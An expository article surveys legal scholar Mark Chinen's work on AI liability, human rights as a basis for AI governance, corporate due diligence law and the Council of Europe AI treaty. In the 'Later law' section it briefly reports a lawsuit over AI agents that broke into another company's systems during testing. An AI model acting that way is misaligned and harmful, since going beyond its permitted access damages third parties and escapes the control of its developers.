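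Chinen is firmer about biased systems. If a company knows that its system has flaws and uses it for hiring, credit or law enforcement, he thinks it must at least have another way to reach or check the decision. A company that screens résumés with AI, for example, should look at who gets a second interview. Checking every decision would be ideal but might be unworkable, so he would start with overall patterns. This duty fits easily within ordinary ideas of fault because it depends on what the company knows and what it fails to do.

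### Later law

So far, the law has fit the early part of Chinen's forecast, in which people adapt old rules, better than the later part about new kinds of responsible agent. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the driver had bent down to look for his phone. The jury could divide the blame between driver and manufacturer because a human was still supposed to be watching the road. The appeal was still pending when business groups filed a brief against the verdict in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and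 in some cases lets claimants rely on a presumption of defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, is closer to Chinen's hard cases, since AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. But Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, which made the attack foreseeable. That claim concerns the company's own conduct, so it does not depend on responsibility by association. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the court decides that the company could not have foreseen what its agents did, the case will come much closer to the gap Chinen described.

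## Human rights as the basis for international AI governance

In his 2019 book, Chinen wrote about who should pay after a machine does harm. He then turned to the earlier stage of deciding what rules AI should follow and what purpose they should serve. He thinks states, companies and many others are already making these rules, and that international human rights should provide their purpose.

### Teaching and speaking on AI

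Chinen's biography for Seattle University's *Ethics and Tech Conference 2025* puts "law" in quotation marks when describing his course on AI law, which fits his view that most of the rules are still forming. It also shows that he was still teaching his older subjects in 2025.

Chinen's talks on AI began in October 2019, the year of his first book, when he moderated a session on autonomous machines for the King County Bar Association in the Seattle area. His curriculum vitae lists five talks on AI in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He spoke on generative AI to the American Bar Association's business law section in April and September, and joined a Washington State Bar Association panel on AI and privacy in May. On 13 September he was a panelist at "AI and the Law: Opportunities and Challenges", a legal ethics session for the state attorney general's office. That December he discussed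 the same issues with the public at a library event on Bainbridge Island.

He is also a member of AI and Faith, which interviewed him about his first book. In January 2021 he gave a keynote address on AI and faith. In Religica Theolab's *Part One* (2021), a podcast on religion and society, he discussed machine learning and whether AI could empathise.

### How rules for AI arise

No single treaty or agency governs AI worldwide. In *The International Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Chinen describes how a body of rules is forming, which the book's abstract calls a "nascent transnational law". He told AI and Faith that it combines hard norms, such as legislation, with soft ones, such as a company's code of ethics. Technology companies, programmers, academics, states and international organisations all contribute, and each responds to what the others do.

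A software company's user agreement, for example, may forbid customers to use its product in ways that violate someone's civil rights. Legislators, particularly in Europe, have begun to turn such private restrictions into law, and European rules then influence what states discuss internationally.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe used the term "ideal AI governance" for a view of what kind of society the rules on AI should produce. Separate rules on safety, privacy, employment and peace do not provide such a view. Chinen uses Dafoe's phrase in the title of his tenth chapter, where he proposes basing this view on human rights.

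On the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, he compared AI governance to a fractal, a shape whose small parts resemble the whole. Many of the same actors use similar tools inside a company, in a state legislature, in Brussels and at the United Nations. The comparison fits his earlier interest in complex systems, though he did not mention that interest on the podcast. He did not claim that the levels are identical, since international rules also depend on the consent of states and on rivalry between them.

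If the levels are connected in this way, a rule that starts locally can end up in an international agreement. But the large technology companies are also active at every level. Frazier suggested that AI companies might favour international rules because they expect them to be weak. Chinen said he did not know what went on in boardrooms, but thought this might be part of their strategy. Leaving AI to lower levels creates a "spaghetti bowl of norms" that treat the same system inconsistently. However, agreement is easier at those levels, and people are more likely to accept the result as legitimate. The European Union recognises this benefit in its principle of subsidiarity, under which decisions belong at the lowest practicable level.

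Chinen connects his faith to this part of his work on governance. In a February 2024 interview, which Rex summarises in *The Intersection of International Governance, Artificial Intelligence, and Faith*, he said that religious traditions give wisdom and strength to communities and individuals, and he hoped that believers would apply their principles in daily life, including any part they have in AI policy. He admitted that a single person can hardly influence international governance directly, but he thought that its norms often begin with individuals' decisions. In his legal writing on AI, he relies on treaties and decades of practice and does not offer a theological argument for human rights.

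### Four objections to human rights

Chinen uses the term "human rights" to mean principles about how to treat people, legal rights, the treaties that list those rights, or the institutions that enforce them. He wants AI governance to rely mostly on the principles, with the enforceable rights as a backstop. For example, a government might use an algorithm to decide who receives welfare benefits. If claimants cannot find out why they were refused, they may be unable to challenge the decision, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to provide an effective remedy when they violate someone's rights. Chinen raises similar concerns about software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, and about chatbots that lead people to reveal private information.

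In his 2022 essay for the magazine of Seattle University School of Law, he lists four criticisms of this approach and calls them valid.

Critics say that human rights protect Western values, and that governments have used them as a pretext for intervening in other countries. Chinen replies that nearly all states have signed at least one of the major human rights treaties and have declared the rights universal. He also thinks human rights give states a common language in which to disagree. Frazier raised the example of AI that can help detect tuberculosis, but only if patients share sensitive information with the government, and suggested that people in Zimbabwe might accept this more readily than people in the West. Chinen said that societies should make such choices for themselves, and that the right to privacy lets them compare and debate their choices. He added that some acts are violations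 in any culture, and gave China's conduct in Xinjiang as an example. China disputes this, but it has defended itself in the language of human rights.

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, agree less on human rights than Chinen suggests. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but has only signed the one on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has done the reverse. Mathias Risse, of Harvard University, notes that China's data protection law resembles Europe's on paper but is subordinate to "national security" and "social stability", which in practice means Communist Party control. Two governments can therefore both promise privacy and mean very different things by it. This casts little doubt on Chinen's claim that shared terms make argument possible, but more on his hope that the argument will lead to "eventual consensus".

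His answer on enforcement is the weakest of the four. He grants that human rights institutions have failed to make powerful states comply and that some governments have been accused of joining them to weaken them. He doesn't rebut this directly, but quotes the researchers Christiaan van Veen and Corinne Cath, who argue that a reputation for violating human rights can be very damaging. He told Frazier that some rights are also binding law, and that violators should be held accountable wherever victims can sue. But reputational pressure works better on a company that sells to the public than on a government that is ready to defend its record.

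The third criticism is that human rights do not cover everything AI affects. For instance, they do not tell an engineer how to write a technical standard. Chinen answers that they can still inform the standard's goals. Land and Wong (2026) would extend the reach of human rights. They argue in *Human rights, datafication, and the democratic governance of AI* that a human rights approach must deal with the data and values that go into AI as well as the harm that comes out. Even so, human rights suit some AI problems better than others. Chinen's essay opens with several imagined scenarios, including a government that tracks ethnic minorities with facial recognition and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The first is clearly a human rights problem, but a state that fears its neighbour's weapons will probably turn to arms control.

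International human rights law binds states but does not apply directly to the private companies that develop most AI. Chinen told Frazier that this was a major weakness. But he argues that companies have already accepted human rights as principles, and that governments can turn those principles into law. He wrote an article about this possibility in 2024.

### Human rights due diligence

Chinen (2024) wrote *AI, business, and international human rights* for the *Journal of Financial Transformation*, which the Capco Institute publishes for readers in finance. He starts from the 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company should carry out human rights due diligence by finding, preventing and accounting for harm from its own operations and business relationships. It should also help to put right any harm it has caused.

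Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft all state that the Guiding Principles inform their human rights policies. However, a company that ignores the principles faces no legal penalty, and no outside body checks its compliance. France and Norway have therefore made due diligence compulsory for larger companies, and Germany has passed a narrower law on labour and the environment.

The EU's AI Act contains a limited version of the same duty. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, including who is likely to suffer harm, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. Chinen found the draft unclear on whether firms had to set up a complaints procedure, though he thought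 legislators clearly expected one.

His main example is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, which covers large companies in every industry. When he wrote the article, the directive was a draft that had just failed to win enough support from member states. The draft's threshold for most companies from outside the EU was €150 million. Chinen told Frazier and colleagues that October that the final version would apply to foreign companies with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU, measured about two years earlier.

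Under the directive's 2024 text, an American AI company with €600 million of turnover in the EU would have to look for harm in its own work and in that of its subsidiaries and suppliers. Chinen's article cites press reports of poor conditions and underage workers at firms abroad that label data for training AI. If the company found such a problem at a supplier, it would have to try to end it and get contractual assurances that the supplier would follow its code of conduct. In an extreme case, it might have to end the relationship. It would also have to run a complaints procedure and report publicly on its efforts. Member states would have to let victims sue for damage caused by certain failures, which Chinen described to Frazier as one of the directive's major developments.

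The EU has since cut back the directive. It postponed the first deadlines in April 2025, and in February 2026 it adopted amendments that raised the threshold for non-EU companies to €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. EU companies are now covered only if they have more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion of worldwide turnover. The amendments also removed the EU-wide civil liability rules, capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and gave companies until July 2029 to comply.

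The company with €600 million of turnover is therefore exempt. Google, Microsoft and other technology giants are far above the new threshold, so Chinen was right that the directive would reach them. But the amendments largely undid the development that impressed him most, and people harmed by these companies must now rely on whatever claims national law allows. The amendments also make the directive weaker evidence for his broader claim that human rights norms for business are becoming binding law, a trend he acknowledged in the article was facing resistance.

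The directive is also limited as a rule for AI because most of its duties concern a company's suppliers, whereas much of the harm people worry about comes from customers, such as a police force that misuses facial recognition. Chinen observed in the article that the draft mainly covered suppliers, which is a more reliable account than his description on the podcast of a broad duty to assess what the technology might do to human rights. Large technology companies restrict what customers may do through terms of use and, in Amazon's case, a moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software, but these restrictions are largely voluntary.

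### Rules that cross borders

The EU can apply its rules to American companies because they do business in Europe. A company may then find it easier to follow European law everywhere, an outcome the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Chinen thinks this raises a problem of legitimacy. If human rights are universal, it should not matter which state enforces them, but states disagree about what the rights require. Giving states too much freedom to interpret the rights would make them less universal, but states with too little freedom could reject them as a foreign imposition.

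A treaty would give every participating state a say, but John Ruggie, who led the work on the Guiding Principles, feared that a general treaty on business and human rights would have to be so abstract that it would achieve little. A United Nations working group had already spent ten years on such a treaty when Chinen wrote his article. The United States opposed it, and the EU pointed to its own legislation as proof that it was already acting.

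Chinen saw the same difficulty in the AI treaty drafted by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The United States wanted the treaty to leave out private companies, while the EU wanted to include them. Chinen wrote that a treaty without them would change little for business, but that the United States, home to most of the major AI companies, would probably not join one that included them.

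The final text is a compromise. States must apply it to their public authorities, but they may either apply the same obligations to private companies or take other suitable measures. The Council adopted the treaty in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, when the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed. To be bound, a state must also ratify the treaty, which enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council. The American signature suggests that flexibility did attract participants, but with the drawback Chinen had predicted.

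### The claim that nobody can control AI

All of this assumes that governments can regulate AI. In an article for the divinity school magazine *Reflections*, Chinen wrote about the "aura of inevitability" around the technology. He told Frazier and colleagues that people have often seen technology as unstoppable, whether because of progress, curiosity or the market. Others call it neutral and would regulate only its effects. A third view is that societies shape technology through political decisions. Chinen worries that talk of inevitability discourages people from trying to make those decisions. He grants that law is slow, but says that people made the same argument about cars, which the law did eventually bring under social control.

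A more serious difficulty is David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. When a technology is new, nobody can predict its effects well enough to know what to regulate. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is too established to regulate. Chinen accepts that the dilemma has no solution. The best response he knows is to ask everyone with a stake in a technology about its possible effects as early as possible. Experts may dismiss people without technical training, but those people will live with the results and know their own communities better than the experts do.

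Early consultation may uncover harm that developers have overlooked, and it gives people a chance to object before a product is widely used, though it cannot reveal effects that nobody foresees. Chinen had modest expectations about how much influence people would have. He compared commenting on a United Nations proposal to writing a letter to the editor, and said he did not know how effective such letters were.

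### Work in 2025 and 2026

Chinen appears to have published nothing new on AI in these two years, and he is not known to have commented publicly on the cuts to the due diligence directive. He has continued to speak, joining an investor and a business professor on AI and Faith's *Foreign Affairs, Spirituality, and Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast that brought together Christian, Jewish and Hindu perspectives. It probably dates from early 2025, because they discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, both in the news that January.

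On 6 June 2025, Chinen was listed as moderator of a panel on international sources of AI regulation at *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an online law conference held by Seattle University. On 18 June he discussed democracy, fundamental rights and "the global picture" with Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, at the university's technology ethics conference. Seattle University School of Law's *Students Earn TILE Certificates and LL.M. Degrees* (2025) reports that by December he had joined a group that advises the university on its AI strategy. The school's *Panelist Biographies* lists him as a speaker at its technology law symposium, scheduled for 29 September 2026.
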